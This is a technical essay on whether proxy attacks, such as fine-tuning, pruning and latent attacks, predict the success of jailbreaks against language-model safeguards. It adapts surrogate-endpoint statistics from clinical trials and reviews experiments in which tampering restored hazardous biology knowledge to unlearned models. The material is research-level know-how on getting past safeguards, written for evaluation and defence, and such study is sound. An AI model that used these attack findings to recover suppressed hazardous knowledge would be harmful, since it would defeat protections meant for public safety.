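Up to size 4, the L∞ score and robustness to the other attacks rose together, so the L∞ score looked like a good proxy. Between 4 and 16, the L∞ score kept rising while robustness to the other attacks fell. An evaluator who had validated the proxy on the first three models would have chosen the wrong model from the full set.

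Evaluators of language models can use several substitutes for unforeseen attacks, some much stronger than others. The weakest is a held-out attack from a known family. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its developers held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that a jailbreak defence rejected 96.4% of attacks when trained on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, and 96.6% when its training also included two families of jailbreak. These defences may generalise well, or the attack families may resemble one another so closely that leaving one out hardly matters. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

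How well a network intrusion detector appears to generalize can depend heavily on which data researchers leave out of its training. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that one detector scored 99.8% against slightly altered versions of attacks it had trained on, but caught only 40.2% of attacks whose type was missing from its training. It did slightly worse, at 37.2%, when trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. Network traffic differs from prompts, but a proxy that predicts new variants of GCG could similarly fail to predict jailbreaks that work by another method.

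A private attack that the defenders have never seen is a stronger test, and Che and colleagues used one from the UK AI Security Institute. Secrecy stops the defenders from tuning the safeguard or the proxy to the attack, even unintentionally. But a secret attack isn't necessarily a new kind of attack, since its inventors have probably read the same papers as everyone else.

An attack is even better if someone invents it after the developer has frozen the model and the evaluator has recorded the proxy's result. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a jailbreak detector, using dated prompts from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The data contain only handwritten, single-message jailbreaks, and they assumed that attackers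 did not know about the detector, so the test leaves out deliberate adaptation.

The dates also need checking. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) fixed the prompts for its image-jailbreak defence on May 31, 2026, and added four attacks to its tests in July, but all four came from existing literature, so they were new only to the test suite. The difference between older and newer attacks also came from the channel they used, not how recent they were.

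An evaluator can go further and change the kind of task. A proxy validated on biology questions might later have to predict whether a jailbreak can turn a model that runs software into a hacking tool. Little evidence of this kind exists. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only known risks with predetermined tests, and 2 were designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour. A new task may not involve a new attack, so the most convincing study would combine this test with the previous one. Even then, attackers may choose a task that the evaluator did not test.

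### When robustness carries over from one attack to another

Theory might fill some of the gap that data leave. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when a model that resists one attack on images will also resist another. They describe an attack N by the set N(x) of all the altered versions of input x that it can produce. The model's risk under the attack is its average loss (a measure of error) when the attacker always picks the worst version:

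L_N = average over x of [largest loss on any x′ in N(x)]

Let S be the attack the developer tested and T the one the attacker uses. If S can produce everything T can, T is a foreseen adversary. Then L_T ≤ L_S, so a good result against S guarantees one at least as good against T. If T can produce everything S can and more, T is an unforeseen adversary, and L_T may be much larger than L_S.

To limit the difference, they measure how far an attack can move the model's internal features h. This quantity, the variation, is

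V(N) = average over x of [largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in N(x)]

and they prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ c × V(T)

where c depends on how sharply the model's output and the loss respond to a change in the features. The developer doesn't know T and so can't calculate V(T). The proof therefore needs an expansion function, a rule s that guarantees V(T) ≤ s(V(S)) for every model of the type in question. It must rise with V(S) and equal zero when V(S) is zero. If such a rule exists, making the features steadier under the known attack also limits the damage from the unknown one.

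Sometimes no such rule exists. For example, if S leaves the input unchanged, V(S) is zero for every model, but V(T) can still be large. Dai and colleagues proved that a rule does exist for certain linear models and attacks that limit the size of the change to an image. For a small neural network, they could only check by experiment. Across 315 saved versions of the network for each known attack, a straight line with a fairly gentle slope bounded V(T). Training one network for steadier features raised its accuracy under a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

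Tampering attacks and jailbreaks do not fit this scheme neatly, because one changes the model and the other changes the prompt, and neither set contains the other. The argument for using tampering as an upper bound depends on whether it can still elicit every behavior a jailbreak can. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) removes the requirement that one attack contain the other. Its bound on the difference in loss adds up how far each attack can move the model's outputs and a term for sampling error. The bound cannot be calculated in advance, because an evaluator would have to know how far the unforeseen attack moves the outputs.

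Their definition of success may be more useful to evaluators. It allows a higher loss for a fixed grace period after a new attack appears, then requires a lower loss once the developer has had time to respond. A claim about a proxy attack could cover only the grace period, much as the hypothetical developer's forecast covers one month.

Work from 2026 has not closed the gap for jailbreaks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus its measured robustness, but only for attacks that make small changes to the input. The proof does not cover jailbreaks, for which the paper offers only an empirical model based on the pattern that less robust models are often more vulnerable. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes an image classifier that performs better than specialised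 ones when the strength of an attack is unknown but its type is familiar.

*Steering Beyond the Support* is closer to the evaluator's problem. It describes a defence trained on simulated versions of the internal activations that jailbreaks produce, without any examples of jailbreak strategies. An evaluator who uses a latent attack relies on the same assumption, that disturbances inside the model resemble the effects of future prompts. No theorem yet supports this assumption for language models, so the case for a proxy has to come from measured results across many safeguards and attacks.

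## Testing statistically whether a proxy predicts the outcome

Medical statisticians have proposed a series of measures for judging whether a surrogate predicts an outcome, most of them meant to fix a flaw in an earlier one. An evaluator can apply the same measures to a proxy attack by running the attack and some held-out jailbreaks on the same requests, with and without a safeguard.

For each request, let S be the share of proxy attempts that fail and T the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, so higher is better for both. Let Z be 1 when the safeguard is present and 0 when it is absent. On average, the safeguard raises S by α and T by β.

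### Prentice's definition and criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition in 1989. A surrogate is valid, on this definition, if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write it as

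f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

where f is a probability distribution and f(S | Z) = f(S) means that the treatment makes no difference to S. For a proxy attack, this means that a safeguard leaves the proxy's success unchanged exactly when it leaves the jailbreaks' success unchanged. Checking this directly would take a large number of experiments, so Prentice offered four criteria that researchers can check within one trial:

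1. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The fourth criterion is the most important. It requires that if fine-tuning fails equally often on two requests, one put to the protected model and the other to the unprotected model, then jailbreaks also fail equally often on them. An input filter would violate this criterion because it stops some jailbreaks but has no effect on fine-tuning.

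The second criterion is awkward in medicine, because a trial that has already shown a clear effect on survival no longer needs a surrogate. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues tried the criteria on two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, using time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The surrogate failed the second criterion because the treatment's effect on survival was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.079). This is less of a problem for an evaluator, who can use held-out jailbreaks to show a clear effect on existing safeguards and needs the proxy only for later safeguards.

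The fourth criterion is harder to satisfy. Researchers check it by adjusting for the surrogate and looking for any remaining effect of the treatment. If they find none, the surrogate may have captured the whole effect, or the study may have been too small to detect the rest.

The adjustment can also mislead in a large study. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that it ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, the requests on which fine-tuning fails may all concern subjects the model never learned when it is unprotected, but also include subjects it learned well when a safeguard suppresses them. Comparing the two groups of requests mixes the safeguard's effect with a difference between the requests. A surrogate can therefore pass the test and still lead to the surrogate paradox, the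 kind of reversal seen in the epoetin trial.

### The proportion explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin replaced the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

PE = (β − β_S) / β

Here β is the treatment's total effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If a safeguard reduces jailbreak success by 40 points overall, but by 10 points when the evaluator compares requests with the same proxy result, then PE = (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75. A surrogate that met Prentice's fourth criterion would have a PE of 1.

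PE can exceed 1, so it is not a true proportion. In the two ovarian cancer trials, β was 0.149 and β_S was −0.051, which gave a PE of 1.34. Read as a proportion, this would mean that the surrogate explained 134% of the effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 1.95.

Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, traced the problem to the formula. Under a linear model it is equivalent to

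PE = (σ_ST / σ_SS) × (α / β)

where σ_ST is the covariance of the surrogate and the outcome within the treatment groups and σ_SS is the variance of the surrogate. Nothing in this expression keeps it between 0 and 1, and even a perfect surrogate can have any positive value. The variance also depends on how precisely researchers measure the surrogate. An evaluator who ran the proxy attack 5 times per request instead of 50 would add noise to S, which would raise σ_SS and lower PE, although the safeguard and the attacks had stayed the same.

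PE is also unstable when β is close to zero, because β is in the denominator. In a study of advanced colorectal cancer, the PE estimate was 0.51, with a confidence interval from −4.97 to 5.99.

### The relative effect and the adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs suggested in 1998 that researchers report two separate numbers instead. The relative effect compares the treatment's effects on the outcome and the surrogate:

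RE = β / α

The adjusted association, ρ_Z, is the correlation between S and T among patients who received the same treatment. For safeguards, it measures the association at the level of individual requests. A safeguard that reduces the proxy's success by 50 points and the jailbreaks' success by 40 has a relative effect of 40/50, or 0.8.

One trial contains enough patients to estimate ρ_Z well. In the ovarian trials, ρ_Z was 0.94, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 0.95. To predict the result of a new treatment, researchers would need the relative effect, but one trial gives only one value each of α and β.

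To predict from a single relative effect, researchers must assume that β is the same multiple of α for every treatment. The safeguard that reduced the proxy's success by 50 points and the jailbreaks' success by 40 has a relative effect of 0.8. If β = 0.8α for every safeguard, another one that reduces the proxy's success by 25 points should reduce the jailbreaks' success by 20. But the first safeguard's results also fit the line β = 30 + 0.2α, which predicts a fall of 35 points. Testing more requests would measure the first safeguard's effects more precisely, but researchers can only tell which line is right by testing a second safeguard.

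### Two kinds of R² from many trials

The 2000 paper by Buyse and colleagues extended both measures to a collection of trials. For patient i in trial j, their model is

Sᵢⱼ = μ_Sⱼ + αⱼZᵢⱼ + ε_Sᵢⱼ
Tᵢⱼ = μ_Tⱼ + βⱼZᵢⱼ + ε_Tᵢⱼ

For a proxy attack, i is a request and j a safeguard. The μ terms are the average results without the safeguard, αⱼ and βⱼ are the effects of safeguard j, and the ε terms are what is left over for each request. The model gives two measures of association:

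R²_indiv = σ_ST² / (σ_SS σ_TT)
R²_trial = d_ab² / (d_aa d_bb)

The first is the squared correlation between the leftover terms, so it extends the adjusted association to several trials. In the second, d_aa and d_bb are the variances of the effects α and β across trials, and d_ab is their covariance. This is the simpler version of R²_trial; the full version also uses the surrogate's average level without treatment to predict β. An evaluator can approximate the simpler version by estimating αⱼ and βⱼ for each safeguard and then fitting a line to those pairs. R²_trial measures the safeguard-level association as the share of the variation in jailbreak effects that the line accounts for.

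The method does not require any treatment to have a significant effect, so a safeguard that barely works still adds a point to the line. Prentice's criteria would have excluded that safeguard.

Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues compared the old and new measures on several sets of trials, including these three. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Disease | PE | RE | ρ_Z | R²_trial | R²_indiv |
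|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 1.34 [0.73, 1.95] | 0.65 [0.36, 0.95] | 0.94 [0.94, 0.95] | 0.94 [0.91, 0.97] | 0.89 [0.87, 0.90] |
| Macular degeneration | 0.61 [−0.19, 1.41] | 1.51 [−0.46, 3.49] | 0.74 [0.68, 0.81] | 0.69 [0.52, 0.86] | 0.48 [0.38, 0.59] |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.51 [−4.97, 5.99] | 1.59 [−15.49, 18.67] | 0.73 [0.70, 0.76] | 0.57 [0.41, 0.72] | 0.57 [0.52, 0.62] |

The surrogate was progression-free survival for the two cancers. For macular degeneration, it was eyesight at six months, used in place of eyesight at one year. PE and RE give almost no useful information about the last two diseases. The R² values show that the surrogate was promising in ovarian cancer and mediocre in the others. It would have saved little time in ovarian cancer, though, because most patients died within a year of progression.

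These three analyses had too few trials, so the researchers mostly treated each hospital in a trial as a separate unit. That gave them more data points, but the hospitals in each trial were all comparing the same drugs. The closest equivalent for an evaluator would be to apply one safeguard to several models. This could show whether the safeguard's effects on the proxy and on jailbreaks vary together, but not whether the relation holds for a different safeguard.

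The choice of unit can also change how well a proxy appears to predict the outcome. *The meta-analytic framework for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) analysed five schizophrenia trials in which 176 investigators had treated the patients. One version of the analysis gave an R²_trial of 0.96 with the trial as the unit and 0.59 with the investigator as the unit. Both figures are uncertain, because the first comes from only five data points and the second relies on many investigators who had treated only a few patients.

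### The surrogate threshold effect

R²_trial has no natural threshold above which a surrogate is good enough, and researchers have been lenient. The review *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found 47 studies that declared this surrogate valid. Only 24 reported an R²_trial of 0.6 or more, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure in 2006. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with a chosen level of confidence, that the treatment has some effect on the outcome. They fit the line through past trials and draw a 95% prediction interval around it, which is the range likely to contain a new treatment's effect on the outcome. The threshold is the value of α at which the lower edge of that interval reaches zero:

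predicted β − 1.96 × √(prediction variance) = 0

Suppose that, across past safeguards, the fall in jailbreak success has a standard deviation of 15 points, R²_trial is 0.81 and the fitted line is β = 0.8α. The standard deviation around the line is 15 × √(1 − 0.81), or about 6.5 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 12.8, so the threshold is 12.8 / 0.8 = 16 points. If a new safeguard reduces the proxy's success by less than 16 points, the evaluator cannot confidently predict that it reduces jailbreaks at all.

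This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows the line exactly. In practice, a small set of safeguards leaves the line uncertain, which widens the interval and raises the threshold. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues point out that the threshold can be too high to be useful even when R²_trial is close to 1. Showing some effect is also a low standard for safety work. An evaluator who needs jailbreak success to fall by at least 20 points can require the lower edge of the interval to be 20 instead of zero, and in this example the proxy's success must then fall by 41 points.

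### Causal effects and causal association

Weir and Taylor describe Joffe and Greene's classification, which divides all these measures into two approaches. The causal-effects approach, which includes Prentice's criteria, combines estimates of how much the treatment changes the surrogate and how much the surrogate changes the outcome. The causal-association approach relates the treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the outcome, without requiring the surrogate to cause the outcome. It includes R²_trial and principal surrogacy, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002. They group patients by the surrogate values each would have with and without the treatment. A surrogate qualifies if the treatment has no effect on the outcome, on average, in the groups where it has no effect on the surrogate. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate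 Endpoints*, call this condition causal necessity and add causal sufficiency, which requires an effect on the outcome wherever the effect on the surrogate is large enough.

Medical researchers who test for principal surrogacy see each patient either with or without the treatment, so they have to estimate the surrogate's value in the other condition. An evaluator can measure the proxy on the same request both with and without the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard doesn't change how often the proxy succeeds on 120 of 200 requests, but lowers jailbreak success on those 120 by 30 percentage points. The proxy then fails the test of causal necessity, which requires that the safeguard have no effect on jailbreaks where it has no effect on the proxy. Refusal training might produce this pattern if a few steps of fine-tuning can undo the training.

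This check is worth running, but it covers only one safeguard at a time. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, report that a surrogate that does well on both kinds of R² will usually also do well on measures based on individual causal effects. When treatment effects differ widely between trials, however, a surrogate can do well on those measures and still do poorly on at least one kind of R².

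### Why checkpoints do not count as extra safeguards

Developing a new safeguard takes far more work than saving another copy of a model during training. An evaluator with only a few safeguards may therefore be tempted to test each one at several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of its training, and to count every copy as a data point. Here is an invented example with four safeguards:

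| Safeguard | Final fall in proxy success | Final fall in jailbreak success | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25 points | 40 points | 1.60 |
| L | 30 points | 35 points | 1.17 |
| M | 35 points | 30 points | 0.86 |
| N | 40 points | 25 points | 0.63 |

The evaluator tests each safeguard at eight evenly spaced checkpoints, and both falls increase linearly from zero. Safeguard K therefore has falls of 3.125 and 5 points at its first checkpoint and 25 and 40 points at its last. Four safeguards with eight checkpoints each give 32 data points.

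The correlation across the 32 points follows from their averages. Write k/8 for the stage of training, with k from 1 to 8. The average of k/8 is 0.5625 and the average of its square is 0.3984. Across the four safeguards, the final falls average 32.5 points for both attacks. Their squares average 1,087.5 for both attacks, and the product of the two falls averages 1,025. So

covariance = 0.3984 × 1,025 − (0.5625 × 32.5)² ≈ 74.2
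variance of each fall = 0.3984 × 1,087.5 − (0.5625 × 32.5)² ≈ 99.1
correlation = 74.2 / 99.1 ≈ 0.75

A standard significance test that treats the 32 points as independent gives a p-value below 0.00001. The proxy looks like a good predictor.

But the four final results lie exactly on the line β = 65 − α, so the correlation between safeguards is −1. Every 5 points of extra resistance to the proxy go with 5 points less resistance to jailbreaks, as they do at each of the eight stages of training. An evaluator who fitted a line to all 32 data points would predict that jailbreak success falls by about 23 points for K and 35 for N, and would choose N. The true falls are 40 and 25, and N's is the smallest of the four.

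The correlation is positive because all four safeguards get stronger against both attacks as training goes on. It shows that more training helps, which the evaluator probably already knew. Adding the untrained model as a ninth checkpoint for each safeguard would add four points at zero and raise the correlation to 0.82 without showing anything new about how the safeguards compare.

An evaluator choosing between safeguards should therefore treat the safeguard as the unit of analysis. Each safeguard contributes one pair of effects, taken from either its final result or an average over its checkpoints. More checkpoints, requests or random seeds can make that pair more precise, but they do not add another. An evaluator deciding when to stop training a particular safeguard should instead use that safeguard's own checkpoints as the data.

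The evaluator can catch this mistake by leaving out one whole safeguard, fitting the line to the others and predicting the missing result. A line fitted to the pooled checkpoints of L, M and N predicts a final fall in jailbreak success of 21 points for K, which is 19 points too low. Leaving out one checkpoint at a time would hide the error, because K's other checkpoints would still be in the data used to fit the line.

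The example also shows that R² leaves out the direction of a relationship, because squaring removes the sign. The four final results have an R²_trial of 1, so the proxy is perfect at the trial level by the definition from 2000. Anyone who knew about the reversal could indeed predict jailbreak success exactly, but an evaluator who saw only the R² would pick the wrong safeguard. A report should therefore always give the slope as well.

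### How many safeguards an evaluator needs

Four real safeguards would be too few to establish a correlation of either −1 or +1. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* gives 10 trials as the minimum for estimating trial-level surrogacy. Its researchers had only two trials, and divided them by region into 28 units with a median size of 170 patients.

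Ten is closer to a bare minimum than a comfortable number. Suppose an evaluator observes a correlation of 0.9 between proxy effects and jailbreak effects, which is an R² of 0.81. A standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, gives these 95% confidence intervals if the safeguards are independent and the measurements exact:

| Number of safeguards | Interval for the correlation | Interval for R² |
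|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.64 to 0.91 |

With 5 safeguards, the data fit anything from a useless proxy to an almost perfect one. With 10, an evaluator can probably rule out a useless proxy but cannot tell a mediocre one from a good one. A usable estimate would take about 20 to 30 safeguards when the relation is this strong, and more when it is weaker.

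Testing more patients in each trial helps much less than adding trials. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* reports simulations in which the true trial-level R² was 0.90. With 5 trials of 60 patients, the typical confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 0.998. With five times as many patients per trial, it still ran from 0.50 to 0.999.

The safeguards also have to differ in how well they work. In simulations of their full model, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues counted how often the fitting procedure reached an answer within 20 rounds. When treatment effects varied widely between trials, it did so in 82% of runs with 10 trials and in every run with 50. When the effects varied little, the figures were 44% and 98%. An evaluator should therefore include weak safeguards as well as strong ones. The safeguards should also use several different methods,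 because twenty versions of refusal training would provide less independent evidence than the table assumes.

Even a large and varied collection cannot fully establish that the proxy will predict the outcome for a safeguard that works by a new method. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues call the assumption that a new treatment will follow the old pattern a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biological knowledge. An evaluator must likewise rely on understanding how the safeguard works.

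### How measurement error distorts R²

An evaluator never observes the true effects αⱼ and βⱼ, only estimates from a limited number of requests. Errors in these estimates can push R² in either direction. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, a set of lecture slides, covers the problem using the ratio κ for each attack:

κ = variance of the estimation error / variance of the true effects

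If R is the true correlation between effects and ρ_e is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, then the correlation that the evaluator should expect to see is

R / √((1 + κ_S)(1 + κ_T)) + ρ_e / √((1 + 1/κ_S)(1 + 1/κ_T))

The first term shrinks the true correlation toward zero. Suppose the true effects of different safeguards have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator tests the protected and unprotected models on separate samples of 200 requests. With success rates near 50%, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 5 points, so κ is 1 for both attacks. If the errors are independent, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4, and R² drops from 0.64 to 0.16. With 2,000 requests in each sample, κ falls to 0.1 and the expected correlation rises to 0.73.

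Researchers can correct for this. In ten early colorectal cancer trials described in Burzykowski's slides, the correction raised the R² between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival from 0.926 to 0.978. The 0.98 that researchers often cite for these trials is therefore the adjusted value.

The second term can create a correlation where none exists. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, of a screening test that had no effect on late-stage cancers or deaths. A standard regression of one estimated effect on the other found a significant relation in 94% of the sets. If one group has fewer late-stage cancers by chance, it will also tend to have fewer deaths, because late-stage cancers are more often fatal. The errors in the two estimated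 effects are therefore correlated, which appears in the regression as a relation between treatment effects.

The researchers then reanalyzed four real trials of ovarian cancer screening, for which an earlier analysis had reported a correlation of 0.99. Two of the four had results compatible with no effect on either measure. The researchers concluded that the trials provide little evidence about whether the surrogate works.

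A proxy attack can have the same bias. If an evaluator draws new requests for each safeguard, one sample may contain many subjects on which the model can give little information, and both the proxy and the jailbreaks will then fail more often. A judge model that misses harmful answers written in one model's style would also make both look weaker. The problem is worst when jailbreaks hardly ever succeed against any of the safeguards, because κ_T then becomes very large and the observed correlation mostly reflects the errors.

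The evaluator can easily prevent some of this by using the same requests for every safeguard, so that an unusually hard set affects them all in much the same way. The evaluator can also run the proxy on one half of the requests and the jailbreaks on the other half, which makes the sampling errors independent. Sampling noise can then hide a real relation but will not systematically create a false one. Measuring the request-level association still requires running both attacks on the same requests, and the evaluator still needs to check a shared judge against human ratings.

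Some researchers doubt that correlations across trials can validate a surrogate. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated cancer screening trials with realistic sizes and death rates. The average correlation was 0.61 when screening prevented deaths only by reducing advanced cancers, and 0.41 when it reduced advanced cancers without preventing any deaths. An observed correlation of 0.5 could easily have come from either case. They recommend testing each step of the causal argument in separate studies instead.

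Their own results give some support to a less drastic remedy. They also used each fitted line to predict the effect on deaths when screening cut advanced cancers by 15%. With the valid surrogate, the upper confidence limit for the relative risk of death averaged 0.93, which indicates a benefit. With the invalid one, it averaged 1.03, which correctly gives no assurance of a benefit. The fitted line and its uncertainty, which are also the basis of the surrogate threshold effect, were more informative than the correlation alone.

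## What experiments with tampering attacks have found

Che and colleagues published the most detailed test of tampering attacks as proxies for jailbreaks in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology, then on nine models from other sources, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning usually elicited at least as much from a model as the best prompt did, while the success of pruning and harmless fine-tuning correlated more closely with the success of prompts. How much an evaluator can rely on either finding depends mostly on whether the 65 models count as 65 independent pieces of evidence or as eight.

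### How the main experiment worked

All 65 models started as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train it to forget hazardous biology, and saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints for each method. The 65th was a model released by the developers of TAR, one of the eight methods.

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that could help someone build a weapon, to measure the knowledge left in each model. Guessing scores 0.25, and the original model scores 0.70. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's score. Each attack had to take the same form for every question, so it couldn't succeed by pushing the model toward the answer to one particular question.

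A model can also lose its biology by losing the ability to write sensible sentences. The researchers therefore gave each model an unlearning score:

(fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (0.70 − 0.25)

The general ability score is a weighted average of scores on three other tests. The method RR cut the WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and the general ability score by 0.01. The difference between these drops is 0.43, which is divided by 0.45 to give an unlearning score of 0.96. TAR cut the two scores by 0.42 and 0.38, so its unlearning score was only 0.09.

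The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the checkpoint of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
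| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an attacker alters the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text toward random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Teaches the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text to unrelated ones | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
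| PB&J | Filters out patterns of activation that the subject depends on | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Prompts recovered little. The best one added 14 points for ELM but only 1 or 2 for five of the other methods. Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to between 0.57 and 0.71. A single step of fine-tuning added more than 25 points for six of the methods. TAR resisted, but its models' writing was often not fluent, so their resistance is not very impressive.

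Fine-tuning on biology papers probably brought back knowledge that the unlearned models still had, rather than teaching them the biology again, because tampering raised the original model's score only from 0.70 to 0.71.

### How much the attacks have in common

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. This method replaces the eleven success figures for each model with a few combined figures, chosen to keep as much of the variation between models as possible. Three combined figures kept 89% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that the attacks work in related ways.

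That 89% may be weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it seems. The researchers centred the figures but do not describe rescaling them, and without rescaling, the attacks with the most variable results have the most influence on the components. For the eight models in the table, the gains from the best tampering attack have about six times the variance of the gains from the best prompt attack. Three components could therefore keep most of the total variation and still describe the prompt attacks badly.

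The prompt attacks correlated closely with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97. Tampering attacks correlated less, both with prompt attacks and with one another. Clustering the attacks placed pruning and harmless fine-tuning next to the prompt attacks that need no gradients. Harmful fine-tuning was separate, and its two forms, LoRA and full fine-tuning, resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled latent ones. An evaluator therefore can't treat "resistance to tampering" as one property that any tampering attack will measure.

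### Fine-tuning as a bound

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks (one LoRA, one full) with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

They then tried the UK AI Security Institute's private attack, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. This single unfamiliar attack beat fine-tuning in five cases, whereas the best of five familiar attacks had beaten it in only one. Fine-tuning's record is still good, but the increase should worry evaluators.

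The bound fails for the original model, which is not among the 65. The best prompt raised its score to 0.75, while the best tampering attack reached 0.71. The difference may arise because the researchers developed the prompt attacks on 64 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, whereas the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers or Wikipedia text. A prompt that makes the model better at multiple-choice tests can add points that restoring knowledge would not.

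A fine-tuning attack gains most of its advantage by undoing a safeguard, so the bound is probably least reliable where there is little to undo. If the one exception among the 65 is an early checkpoint that had forgotten very little, the explanation is the same as for the original model. The exception is a more serious problem if it is a late checkpoint of a strong method.

### Pruning and harmless fine-tuning as predictors

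Harmful fine-tuning was more useful for bounding the success of prompt attacks than for predicting it. It returned most of the models to nearly the same score, whether prompts could recover 1 point or 14, so its results are little help in telling which of them is more vulnerable to prompts.

Embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated positively with the prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues tested the institute's private attack, the correlations generally weakened, but those for pruning and harmless fine-tuning still had p-values near zero. In a talk on the study, Casper therefore recommended pruning as a quantitative proxy and fine-tuning as a conservative estimate.

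The researchers caution in a footnote that the 65 points are not independent, so they use the p-values only as a guide to the shape of the data and not as a formal test. They also weighted each model by its unlearning score, which sensibly stops broken models from driving the result but leaves even less data. With these weights, the eight models in the table count as about six and a half equally weighted methods.

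Tampering results were weaker predictors when the task changed. The institute has its own test of hazardous biology, separate from WMDP-Bio, and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.64. The researchers removed the part of each model's score on the institute's test that could be predicted from its WMDP-Bio score, then tried to predict the rest from tampering results. Most of the correlations were weak, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again exceptions. The researchers concluded that an evaluator may learn something from tampering about new attacks on a familiar task, but not much about a new task.

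### What tampering adds to prompt attacks

On average, tampering attacks did not reliably add information for an evaluator who already runs several prompt attacks. Che and colleagues predicted the success of each prompt attack, averaged the results, and found that adding tampering attacks to the predictors did not consistently improve the fit. Correlations between prompt attacks were as high as 0.97, which left little for tampering attacks to explain.

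The result was different when the target was the worst case, meaning the success of the strongest of six prompt attacks on each model, including the institute's. The researchers left out one whole unlearning method at a time and predicted its results from the others, which is the right precaution with pooled checkpoints. The best set of four prompt attacks reached r = 0.77 (r² = 0.59), and the best set of four that could also include tampering attacks reached r = 0.83 (r² = 0.69).

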